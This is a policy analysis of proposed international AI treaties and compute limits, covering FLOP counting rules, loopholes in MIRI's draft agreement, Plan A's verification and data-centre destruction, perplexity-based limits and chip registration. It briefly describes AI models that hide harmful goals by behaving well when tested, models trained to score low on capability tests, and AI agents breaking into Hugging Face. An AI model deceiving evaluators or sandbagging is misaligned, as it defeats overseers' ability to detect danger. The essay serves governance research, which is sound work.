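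Despite its name, the Pause Button works much like a fixed ban. Training stops at a set amount of computation, whatever the model can do, and some of the proposed chips would enforce this limit themselves. The main addition compared with MIRI's agreement is a method for deciding when to lower the limit.

### The deal in Plan A

Plan A starts with a halt and then lets development resume slowly. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China first declare their computing infrastructure, and new training runs stop worldwide while inspectors check that data centres only run existing models. This halt is stricter than MIRI's agreement, which does not restrict small training runs. Training resumes after long negotiations, and each government regulates its own companies while the others watch.

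From then on, the main cap is on what AI systems can do, and both countries raise it at the same time and at the same rate (Scott Alexander, 2026). In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the best human experts. According to *Introducing Plan A*, secure data centres could contain AIs at that level even if the AIs had harmful goals, and researchers could use them to work out how to control smarter ones. The countries also cap economic growth at one doubling a year, using tradable permits for computation.

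A ceiling on capability needs a unit other than FLOP. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written by AI Futures Project staff, proposes one for American regulation. This is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, with some tests kept secret to make cheating harder. A treaty could state its ceiling in points on that index. The two governments would still have to agree on the tests, and a developer could keep a model's score down by training it to do badly on them.

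Verification depends on knowing where the chips are. *Plan A* estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing AI chips and move them to sites that both sides inspect, using monitoring devices that would take a year or two to develop. Alexander reports the Plan A team's calculation that a secret project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. This estimate is uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects.

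This deadline is one reason given for preferring Plan A to what it calls "Plan S", a long or permanent halt, of which MIRI's agreement is the main example. The other is that treaties collapse. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about three decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years by Alexander's count. One of Plan A's authors estimates a 35 to 40 percent chance that an AI deal would dissolve or lose much of its effect within five years. After a collapse the race would resume, perhaps in worse conditions, so Plan A aims to use the calm while the deal lasts.

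The arms-control record supports this less clearly than the authors suggest. If an AI treaty lasted two years, both Plan A and MIRI's agreement would fail. If it lasted thirty, a halt would give researchers that long to work on control. Plan A has a clear advantage only if the deal survives roughly a decade and the more capable AIs trained during that time help make later ones safe. The authors largely accept this condition, writing that people should prefer Plan S if they expect the deal to be stable and see little safety benefit in training more capable systems early.

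### Open research and the destruction of data centres

Under Plan A, companies must publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, which the AI Futures Project calls "total research transparency". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, says in the interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that this would let outside researchers find safety problems, rival governments see whether a company was acting recklessly, and the public learn what values a company was putting into its AI. He adds that slower companies and countries would catch up, so no single firm would control the only advanced systems.

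Companies would give outsiders access to their models but keep the parameters of frontier models private, because a secret project could use published parameters to start its own intelligence explosion. Anyone with the parameters can also remove a model's safeguards, which might let terrorists use it to design biological weapons. MIRI's agreement takes nearly the opposite approach to algorithms and restricts research on them.

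If a country breaks the deal, its rival's final remedy is to put that country's new data centres out of use. China would build its new centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other's army could easily reach them. If the deal dissolved, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its own chips to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Kokotajlo aims to return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before the deal, so that a renewed race would be no faster than the old one.

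In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that the remedy matters so much because the plan itself creates much of the danger. Software progress pauses from about 2030, but the stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal broke down in 2040 and the data centres survived, the race would resume with about 10,000 times as much computing power. Larsen accepts that building the data centres is wise only if secret projects are a serious threat and both verification and destruction work reliably. Destruction is the hardest of these to test in advance, since a real trial would destroy the hardware.

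### Limits on the share of computation

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) asks AI companies to cap the share of computation they spend on making AI more capable. Companies could adopt the cap without a treaty. Larsen and Dean, who also co-wrote Plan A, hope that regulators could later build on it.

Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 percent of its computation for capabilities research and 19 percent for serving customers. If capabilities research were capped at 15 percent, the company would have to move the other 49 percent to customers, safety research or other uses. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably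 too little to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to establish Plan A or Plan S.

A cap on the share covers the many small experiments that a limit on single training runs would miss. But it allows more research as a company buys chips, whereas a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run stays fixed. The company in the example would cut its capabilities research to less than a quarter of its old level, then return to that level once its total computation had grown about 4.3 times.

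Larsen and Dean acknowledge that the category is also hard to define. They count any computation that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Training a model to spot errors in other models' code might do both, and an auditor would have to decide how to classify it. They think the exact definition matters little as long as companies cannot make large capability gains through work classified as something else, but someone must still judge which gains are large.

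Lifland and colleagues had earlier avoided part of this problem in their options for American law. One option would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computation for outside customers and 25 percent for safety work whose code and results they publish, with few exceptions. Auditors could then check whether a company had published the work, and would not have to decide what it was for. Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, so compliance would depend mainly on a date.

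In the long run, they would prefer a ceiling on each company's risk, as estimated by independent assessors. Their example is less than 1 percent existential risk per month, though they admit that such estimates are subjective. A company just under that ceiling could run a risk of about 11 percent a year, more than 5,000 times the 0.002 percent that the Observatory suggested. Both figures are only illustrations, but the gap shows how little the phrase "unacceptable risk" specifies by itself.

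### A dispute over a dangerous ability

Suppose an American company is halfway through a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP when a government evaluator reports that the model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The company replies that the model only repeated textbook biology and that the test proves nothing. Under MIRI's agreement, this dispute would not matter because the run is five times the allowed size, but the other proposals lead to different results.

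| Proposal | What happens after the report | Who settles the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | The state must pause the model's development if the institutes find an unacceptable risk | The safety institutes |
| Compute Pause Button, with a limit of 10^25 FLOP | Training continues, though the test may inform a later change to the limit | No one needs to |
| Plan A | The two governments discuss whether to ban the practice | The governments, by bargaining |
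| Larsen and Dean's 15 percent cap | Training continues if the run fits within the cap | No one needs to; an auditor checks only the share |
| Lifland and colleagues' risk ceiling | The company is in violation if its estimated risk exceeds the ceiling | Independent assessors, under government rules |

The company's complaint could well be right. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that a model without a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing a test for the ability does not necessarily make a model dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about viruses may not be able to help someone make one. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. A trial might settle the dispute, but it would take time, and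 someone would have to decide whether the company may keep training in the meantime.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty sets two different standards for judging a model's risk. One sentence requires that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The next requires a pause if they determine that it does. When the evidence is unclear, the institutes may be neither convinced that the model is safe nor able to determine that it is dangerous. The American government could then cite the second sentence to let its company continue, while China cited the first to demand a pause. The provisions include no appeal, second test or deadline, so the two governments could disagree indefinitely about whether the treaty required a pause.

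Plan A has even less procedure. In its scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model acquire new skills after its release. American regulators want a ban because safety tests take place before release, but Chinese regulators see no problem. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who "bargain and threaten" until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that agreements usually exist to replace this kind of contest with rules. It points out that the plan has detailed arrangements for destroying data centres but almost none for resolving a disagreement before that point.

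One Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that even without one, open research with a threat of destruction would be a large improvement. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which officials were in constant contact instead of signing a set of rules and going home. That may be a realistic view of how rivals cooperate, but in the dispute over the virus, neither government could point to a term the other had broken, and the only penalty the plan describes in detail would wreck both countries' new data centres.

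### Whether anyone would recognise the danger in time

Supporters of a fixed ban object that a conditional treaty lets companies build the dangerous model before anyone decides whether to stop it. Kokotajlo, who prefers slow development to a lasting halt, explains why that decision could come too late. Rodriguez asked him why companies could not fix problems as they appeared, as OpenAI might after its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Kokotajlo answered that some failures stay hidden. A capable model with harmful goals may detect that it is being tested and behave well until it no longer needs to. Evaluators would then find nothing to report, so the treaty's condition for a halt would never be met.

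Politics could cause further delay. Scholefield and colleagues recognise that people may respond only after AI has caused concrete harm, and they recommend public reporting of incidents partly for that reason. An institute that found an unacceptable risk would also be asking its government to halt a leading national company, perhaps based on one disputed test.

Defenders of the conditional approach can reply that its oversight starts well before a halt. The institutes would examine large models repeatedly during training, so they might catch a growing ability before training ended. A fixed limit can also come too late if better algorithms make a smaller model dangerous. If no government would sign a strict ban, a conditional treaty would at least put inspectors and shared tests in place before a crisis.

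The reply works best for dangers that tests can reveal, such as help with making a virus. It is much weaker for a model that conceals its abilities. Against such a model, the treaty's best defence is the requirement that developers convince the institutes that a model is safe, because doubt would then count against the developer. But Scholefield and colleagues accept that research on how to provide such evidence is at an early stage. An institute that took the requirement seriously might have to pause most frontier training soon after the treaty took effect. Governments that had signed because a halt seemed remote would then face nearly the same burdens as under a ban.

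## How each draft measures a forbidden training run

Two governments that ban training above 10^24 FLOP can still disagree about whether a particular run broke the ban. They also need to agree on which operations count, where one run ends and the next begins, and how much error to tolerate. MIRI's agreement has a careful rule for counting operations, but it is vague about where a run ends and includes no margin for measurement error.

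### Which operations count

Computers store numbers in formats of different sizes, and MIRI's reference format is 16-bit (FP16). An H100 works about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers (FP8), and more slowly with more precise 32-bit numbers. If a treaty converted all operations into 16-bit equivalents, a developer could halve the official size of a run by switching to 8-bit numbers.

Scher and colleagues' agreement prevents developers from lowering their count by choosing a different number format. Under Article II, a developer counts the operations in the format the run used, then calculates the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, and the higher figure applies. The article doesn't specify how to convert between formats. But the agreement elsewhere rates chips by multiplying their speed by the length of the numbers in bits, so an 8-bit operation presumably counts as half a 16-bit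 one and a 32-bit operation as two. On that basis, a run of 8 × 10^23 8-bit operations would still count as 8 × 10^23, because its 16-bit equivalent is lower. A run of 6 × 10^23 32-bit operations would count as 1.2 × 10^24, which is over the limit. The same rule appears in Article II of the draft that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

The wording leaves a gap for runs that mix number formats. Suppose a company performs 6 × 10^23 operations with 8-bit numbers and 3 × 10^23 with 32-bit numbers. The raw total is 9 × 10^23, and so is the 16-bit equivalent, because the 8-bit part halves and the 32-bit part doubles. If the company compares the two totals, the run is below the limit. If it takes the higher figure for each operation separately, each part counts as 6 × 10^23, and the total of 1.2 × 10^24 breaks the ban. The gap would rarely matter, because few developers would use so many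 32-bit operations, and one more sentence in the article would close it.

Repeated work is a more common problem. Engineers often estimate training computation as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). By that formula, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10^23 FLOP. But many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, which can raise the figure to about eight operations per parameter for each token, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Article II refers to "mathematical operations done", so the repeated work seems to count. A company that relied on the usual formula could therefore exceed the limit in a run it had declared as legal.

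### The sixteen-chip calculation

MIRI would let clusters of up to 16 H100s go unmonitored, a size it chose partly to fit its training limits. Such a cluster trains at about 16 × 989 × 10^12, or 1.58 × 10^16, FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation, meaning that a real run achieves half the chips' theoretical speed, but using 8-bit numbers doubles that speed and so offsets the loss. Dividing each training limit by the cluster's speed gives the time it needs to reach that limit.

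| Limit | FLOP ÷ FLOP per second | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold, 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^5 seconds | 7.3 days |
| Post-training limit, 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^6 seconds | 73 days |
| Strict Threshold, 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds | 2 years |

These times depend on the double count. If an 8-bit operation counted as only half a FLOP, all three would be twice as long.

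Scher and colleagues conclude that people could reach 10^22 FLOP on undeclared chips, but that reaching the prohibited threshold would be somewhat impractical. Their conclusion is fair for a run lasting two years but less convincing for post-training, because a small company could pass the 10^23 FLOP limit on undeclared chips in about ten weeks.

The assumption about utilisation also affects outside checks on a run. If inspectors know only that 16 H100s trained a model for 7.3 days with 8-bit numbers, they cannot tell whether the run crossed 10^22 FLOP, because it would have used 6 × 10^21 at 30 percent utilisation and 1.2 × 10^22 at 60 percent. The agreement lets inspectors measure power use and repeat declared jobs in declared facilities, which would narrow the range, but a cluster of 16 chips need not be in a declared facility.

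### One run or many

Article II defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters by learning or search. This includes the first large run, fine-tuning on new data, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. A run spread across several buildings is still one computation, so a developer cannot lower the count by splitting it between sites, though splitting it over time might work.

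Article IV of the agreement bans any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. The agreement does not specify whether successive runs on one model count together towards this limit. Suppose a company owns a model older than the agreement and trains it nine more times, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time. Each run is below the limit, but together they use 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The company would point out that the limit applies to a "run", while a rival government could answer that nine planned stages form a single optimisation process.

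The approval rule makes this gap less serious, because either the American or the Chinese inspectors may refuse any run above 10^22 FLOP. By the fourth or fifth request, they would presumably notice what the company was doing. The book's draft offers weaker protection, because under its *Article IV* an application succeeds if the treaty's agency does not reply within 30 days, although the agency can keep extending the deadline.

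Neither draft requires approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could finish a run of 9 × 10^21 FLOP in about six and a half days, or 55 such runs in a year. A developer could use all 55 to train the same model, for a total of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, without any inspector hearing of them. That is five times the post-training limit, yet none of it is reportable unless the runs are counted together. An accuser could cite the general ban on activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, but that phrase does not specify how many small runs count as a large one.

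The definition does seem to add runs together for hyperparameter searches, in which developers train many small models to find good settings, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. Article II counts "large-scale hyperparameter searches" as training runs. A search with 300 trials of 5 × 10^21 FLOP each would then be one run of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the Strict Threshold, even though no single trial would need approval. But the article does not define "large-scale", and a developer could describe the same trials as 300 separate experiments.

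The boundary between pre-training and post-training is also open to argument, and the limit for pre-training is ten times the limit for post-training. Pre-training is the run that first sets a model's parameters, before any adaptation to a particular task or domain. Post-training is any run after that. A developer might train a new model with 7 × 10^23 FLOP on predicting text and then 2 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming. If all of this is pre-training, the total of 9 × 10^23 is legal with approval. If the second stage is post-training, it is twice the permitted size. Reinforcement learning counts as pre-training only if it comes before the model's adaptation to a task or domain, so the legality of the second stage depends on whether mathematics and programming count as domains.

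Scher and colleagues' commentary makes the question harder to settle. They write that the post-training limit is meant for models older than the agreement, which would allow the new model. But Article IV bans "any" post-training run above the limit, and Article II mentions older models only as an example, so the company could rely on the commentary while its accuser relied on the articles.

California's SB 53 avoids much of this trouble because its threshold applies to the model. The total of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. MIRI could adopt a similar rule, but it would have to decide who counts the operations when a model's parameters are public, since thousands of people may fine-tune the same model. If all their work counted towards one limit, a hobbyist could break the treaty with an hour of training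 once other people's training had reached that limit.

### Computation spent on making data

Companies increasingly use one AI model to write training material for another. Generating this material does not change the first model's parameters, so it is not a training run under Article II, and the computation apparently does not count towards any limit. A company could use 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate text and 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a new model on it. It would then declare a training run of only 5 × 10^23 FLOP, although it had used 1.3 × 10^24 in total.

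Reinforcement learning complicates this reading because the model generates its own training material during the run. It writes many attempted answers, a grader scores them, and the developer uses the scores to update the parameters. If generating those attempts is part of the "computational process" that optimises the model, the computation it uses counts toward the total. Two companies could therefore generate the same amount of text and have different totals, because one generated it before the run and the other during it.

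Here too, the approval rule gives inspectors some control over runs above 10^22 FLOP. They could ask where the data came from and refuse the run if the answer did not satisfy them, but this would be at their discretion, since no article requires them to count the computation used to generate the data. The European Union's AI Act is clearer, with an explanatory passage that counts synthetic data generation, along with pre-training and fine-tuning, towards its threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

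### Overshooting by accident

A company must estimate the total FLOP before it begins a run that needs approval, and the estimate may be wrong. Suppose American and Chinese inspectors approve a run of 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but hardware failures force the company to repeat several days of work and the total reaches 1.01 × 10^24. Article IV has no exception for accidents. Once the government learns of the excess, it must report and halt the run, and the company may resume only with the technical body's approval.

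It is less clear how serious the offence would be. The agreement presumes that a developer is trying to build superintelligence if the work is both unauthorised and over the limits. The company would argue that the inspectors had authorised the run, and its accuser would reply that they had authorised only 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The technical body can approve small changes to the training procedure in advance, but the agreement does not mention a margin for miscounted operations, so a cautious company would plan to finish well below the limit.

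If the government discovers the excess only after the run has finished, there is nothing left to halt, and Article IV has no rule for what happens to the model. Ordering the company to delete it might not satisfy a rival state. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that states may be unable to prove to each other that every copy of a dangerous model is gone, since software is easy to copy and the parameters of leading open models fit in about a terabyte.

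The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits, set a clear limit of 150 kilotons, but the two sides argued for years over whether Soviet tests had exceeded it. The United States estimated the size of the tests from seismic waves, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, which Moscow denied. Many American seismologists also thought the estimates were too high, because the rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan weakened the waves less than the rock beneath the American test site in Nevada. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure. An AI treaty could face a similar dispute over utilisation, which inspectors need to know to convert chip time into FLOP. The two governments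 also had an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but MIRI's agreement has no equivalent.

### What the other proposals count

Miotti and Wasil's treaty applies its thresholds to AI systems. This wording supports adding up the computation from successive runs, since a model remains the same system even if its owner trains it again. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves the counting method to the safety institutes, so its signatories would have to settle all these questions later. Aguirre's cap on running speed would also limit how fast a model could generate training data, but a developer could generate more by running it for longer.

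Al Ramiah and colleagues define FLOP as the number of calculations in a training run. Their discussion of thresholds has no rule for number formats, successive runs or generated data. They would build some limits into the chips, which could make the count more reliable. But a chip that counts operations would still need a rule for when to reset the counter, and that rule would have to define when a run ends.

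| Text | What the limit applies to | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement and the book's draft | Each training run, with a lower limit for post-training | Operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | An AI system | Training FLOP |
| Aguirre | Training, and the speed of running a model | FLOP for training; FLOP per second for running |
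| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Development above a compute threshold | Whatever the safety institutes decide |
| Compute Pause Button | A training run or a chip cluster | FLOP for a run; FLOP per second for a cluster |
| Plan A | What AI systems can do | Ability |
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model | Cumulative FLOP, including fine-tuning and generated data |
| California's SB 53 | A model | The original run and the developer's later training |

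### How quickly a limit goes out of date

Even a perfect count of operations would become a worse measure of a model's ability as training methods improved. If training efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 27 in three years. They note that the size limit for unmonitored clusters would have to fall at the same rate to keep its original effect.

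| Years after the start | Size of the original run that 10^24 FLOP can match | Training limit needed for the same protection | Cluster limit needed for the same protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 of an H100 |

After three years, a single H100 would exceed the cluster limit, so inspectors would be looking for individual chips, which is a very different job from looking for data centres.

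Several other estimates are close to threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that the computation needed to reach a set level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. It also cites a separate study's finding of a threefold annual gain, and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But Barnett reports a much wider range, from 3 to 60 times a year. At the top of that range, the limit of 10^24 would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^22 after one year and to 4.6 × 10^18 after three, which one H100 could complete in under an hour and a half. Even if such a pace didn't last for three years, a limit revised annually could fall badly behind.

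These calculations assume that research continues freely. MIRI's agreement restricts research partly to keep its limits from becoming outdated, and the limits would last longer if the restrictions worked. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would be necessary if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Operators can also improve a model's answers by letting it run longer, and a limit on training does not count that computation.

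Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limit, and that regulators have a way to act quickly. They cite the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the FLOP threshold without sending a new law through the full Parliament. The panel would still need a way to measure developers' progress.

### Perplexity as an alternative

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki thinks most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly harness it.

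At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that came next a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average over a test text, and perplexity is e raised to that average. Better models have lower scores on both. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

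A limit on perplexity, unlike a limit on FLOP, would account for more efficient algorithms. If a new algorithm reached the same loss with a third of the computation, the developer would have to stop after using a third as much. An employee of METR, which evaluates frontier models, considers perplexity much better than compute alone because efficiency gains seem to drive much of the acceleration in AI research (quoted by Mowshowitz, 2026, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Loss also falls gradually during training, so inspectors could watch a run approach the limit.

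OpenAI published the log-perplexity scores of 13 models on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity went from falling 2 percent a year to falling 14 percent.

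Loss can fall through larger training runs as well as better methods, so this does not mean that a FLOP limit now ages seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Once it solved the problem, it applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained larger models with computing power it already had, on this account. Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

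If gw is right, a FLOP limit would have caught the part of the change that came from larger training runs but missed the part that came from better methods. At a threefold gain per year, a company that applied two years of improvements at once could make a limit nine times weaker between annual reviews.

Pachocki proposes company commitments rather than a treaty. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, but objects to relying on loss.

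Kaplan mainly objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Developers measure it after pre-training, so it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit based only on loss might have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

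The limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which creates its own alignment problems. Lorica, citing Anthropic's reply, adds that companies held at the limit could spend the time finding better ways to train. Companies could also game the measure. For instance, a developer could leave code out of the pre-training data so that the model scores poorly on a test made of code, then teach it to program afterwards.

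Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because developers divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 6 on a phrase. A model that divides the phrase into three tokens has a loss per token of 2 and a perplexity of 7.4, while one that divides it into two has a loss per token of 3 and a perplexity of 20. Inspectors could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. They would still need a test text that both governments trusted and that no developer had seen, because a model trained on the test would get a misleadingly good score. OpenAI's private code might serve as a test for OpenAI, but China would be very unlikely to accept it as a treaty standard.

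Even with a fair perplexity test, nobody would know which score was dangerous. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. FLOP limits have the same weakness, but anyone can calculate in advance roughly how much computation a run will use. FLOP limits also cover reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't measure.

A treaty could therefore keep FLOP as the legal limit and use loss to decide when to lower it. MIRI's agreement already gives inspectors most of the access they would need. The Coalition Technical Body may request copies of a model at any stage of an approved run, so it could test a copy saved before reinforcement learning on its own secret text. If the loss was lower than earlier models had achieved with the same computation, the limit had probably become too high. But inspectors would learn this only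 from runs above 10^22 FLOP, and a developer with a much more efficient method might never need to train a model that large.

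## Which chips must be registered

A limit on training computation can be enforced only on runs that somebody knows about, and from outside a data centre, a forbidden run looks much like any other heavy use of computers. Chips are easier to track than runs. If a government lists the large stocks of AI chips on its territory and its rivals can confirm that the list is complete, inspectors can monitor those chips, and nobody there has enough unlisted chips for a large run.

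The hard part of registration is confirming that the list is complete. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject a voluntary register. They also reject plans that track only new chips, because they think the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips. Old chips could therefore remain dangerous even if, as supporters of those plans can argue, they soon make up a small share of the world's computing power. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours.

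### Declared sites and the register

Under Article V of MIRI's agreement, each party has 120 days to register its covered chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. The register must give the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available, and it must be updated at least every 90 days. Serial numbers let an inspector compare the chips in a rack with the register and the manufacturer's sales records.

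The chips could remain privately owned. A large data centre could stay where it is if its owner accepted monitoring, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors must be able to reach the sites, for example within 12 hours from an international airport, and the technical body can tell a country to use fewer sites. Concentrating the chips also makes them easier to disable if a country persists in breaking the agreement.

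Scher and colleagues concede that moving the chips could take longer than 120 days, because some declared sites would need more space and power. Their Appendix D gives a different timetable, in which authorities monitor clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents from day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of between 16 and 100 take until the second year. Article V has no such stages, so a government that followed the appendix would be in breach on day 121 for every 24-chip cluster it had not yet found. Scher and colleagues mention staged deadlines as an alternative in their commentary, but warn that these would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

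### Where a covered cluster begins

Article II covers a chip cluster if it exceeds either 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of memory, the total attached to 16 H100s. The examples below use the manufacturers' specifications and assume that the chips are in one place.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Memory | Covered under Article II? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two eight-chip H100 servers | 16 | 1,280 GB | No, exactly at both limits |
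| Three eight-chip H100 servers | 24 | 1,920 GB | Yes, on both tests |
| Nine H200s | 9 | 1,269 GB | No |
| Ten H200s | 10 | 1,410 GB | Yes, on memory |
| Fourteen H20s | 2.1 | 1,344 GB | Yes, on memory |
| One eight-chip B200 server | 18.2 | 1,440 GB | Yes, on both tests |
| Thirty-two Google TPU v6e chips | 29.7 | 1,024 GB | Yes, on computing power |

Article II covers clusters greater than 16 H100-equivalents, while Article V lets clusters of less than 16 stay outside declared sites. Neither description fits a cluster of exactly 16, which is what an ordinary purchase of two eight-chip H100 servers provides. Such a cluster is probably exempt, because Article V first describes the exempt chips as those that are not part of a covered cluster. Changing "less than 16" to "16 or less" in Article V would remove the doubt.

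The memory limit is meant to stop people from training a large model across many small sites. In one common method, each site holds a full copy of the model, trains it on part of the data and exchanges updates with the others. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 GB can hold a model of roughly 80 billion parameters. Barnett also suggests a memory limit as a possible first response if this kind of training improves.

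The limit has odd effects on chips with a lot of memory and little speed, such as the H20, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market under American export controls. A Chinese company with fourteen H20s would have to register them, even though they have about the computing power of two H100s and an American company with 16 H100s would not have to register. Appendix D restates the definition without the memory test, and under that version neither the fourteen H20s nor the ten H200s would need registering. The article would presumably prevail, but officials might well use the appendix when searching for chips.

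As chips get faster, the rule also covers smaller buyers. A laboratory needs three H100 servers to exceed the limit, but only one server of the newer B200s.

### Chips in shared buildings and separate cities

Chips count as a networked cluster if they are physically co-located, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owners have networked them to work on the same task. The last condition covers chips at distant sites joined by slow connections. Suppose a company puts 16 H100s in each of 100 towns and trains one model on all of them. If the slow links did not reduce efficiency, it could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. The 1,600 chips are legally one cluster, but an inspector who visited any one town would find only a permitted number of chips. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the pattern of data transfers, but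 doubts that this would catch a competent adversary.

"Physically co-located" is hard to apply to shared data centres, where many companies rent space. If five tenants each keep one eight-chip H100 server in the same building, it contains 40 H100s, although no tenant owns more than eight and the servers are not connected. Article II gives three such servers "residing in the same building" as an example of a covered cluster and doesn't mention ownership. On that reading, the third tenant's arrival would make the first two tenants' servers subject to registration. Counting by owner would let one person divide a large cluster among shell companies to avoid registration. Counting by building is probably safer, but a treaty would then need to make the landlord responsible for the total.

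The definition also covers "any set of AI chips", without explicitly requiring the chips to be near each other or connected. Under a literal reading, a dealer with 17 H100s, one in each of 17 cities, has a covered cluster. The commentary refers to sets of interconnected chips, so the intended meaning is probably narrower.

The agreement leaves the precise definition of "AI chips" to an annex. Article II describes them as chips designed primarily for AI, and adds that the term may include other hardware that can be effectively repurposed. An animation studio with fifty NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics cards on a fast network would be slightly over the limit if the cards counted as AI chips, since the agreement's formula gives each about a third of an H100's computing power. NVIDIA sells the card mainly for games and graphics, but people also train models on it. The commentary would include any chips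 that someone could configure to train or run AI, while the studio could argue that its cards were not "designed primarily" for AI. An annex could settle this by listing the chip models covered, if someone kept the list up to date.

### Sales, scrap and new production

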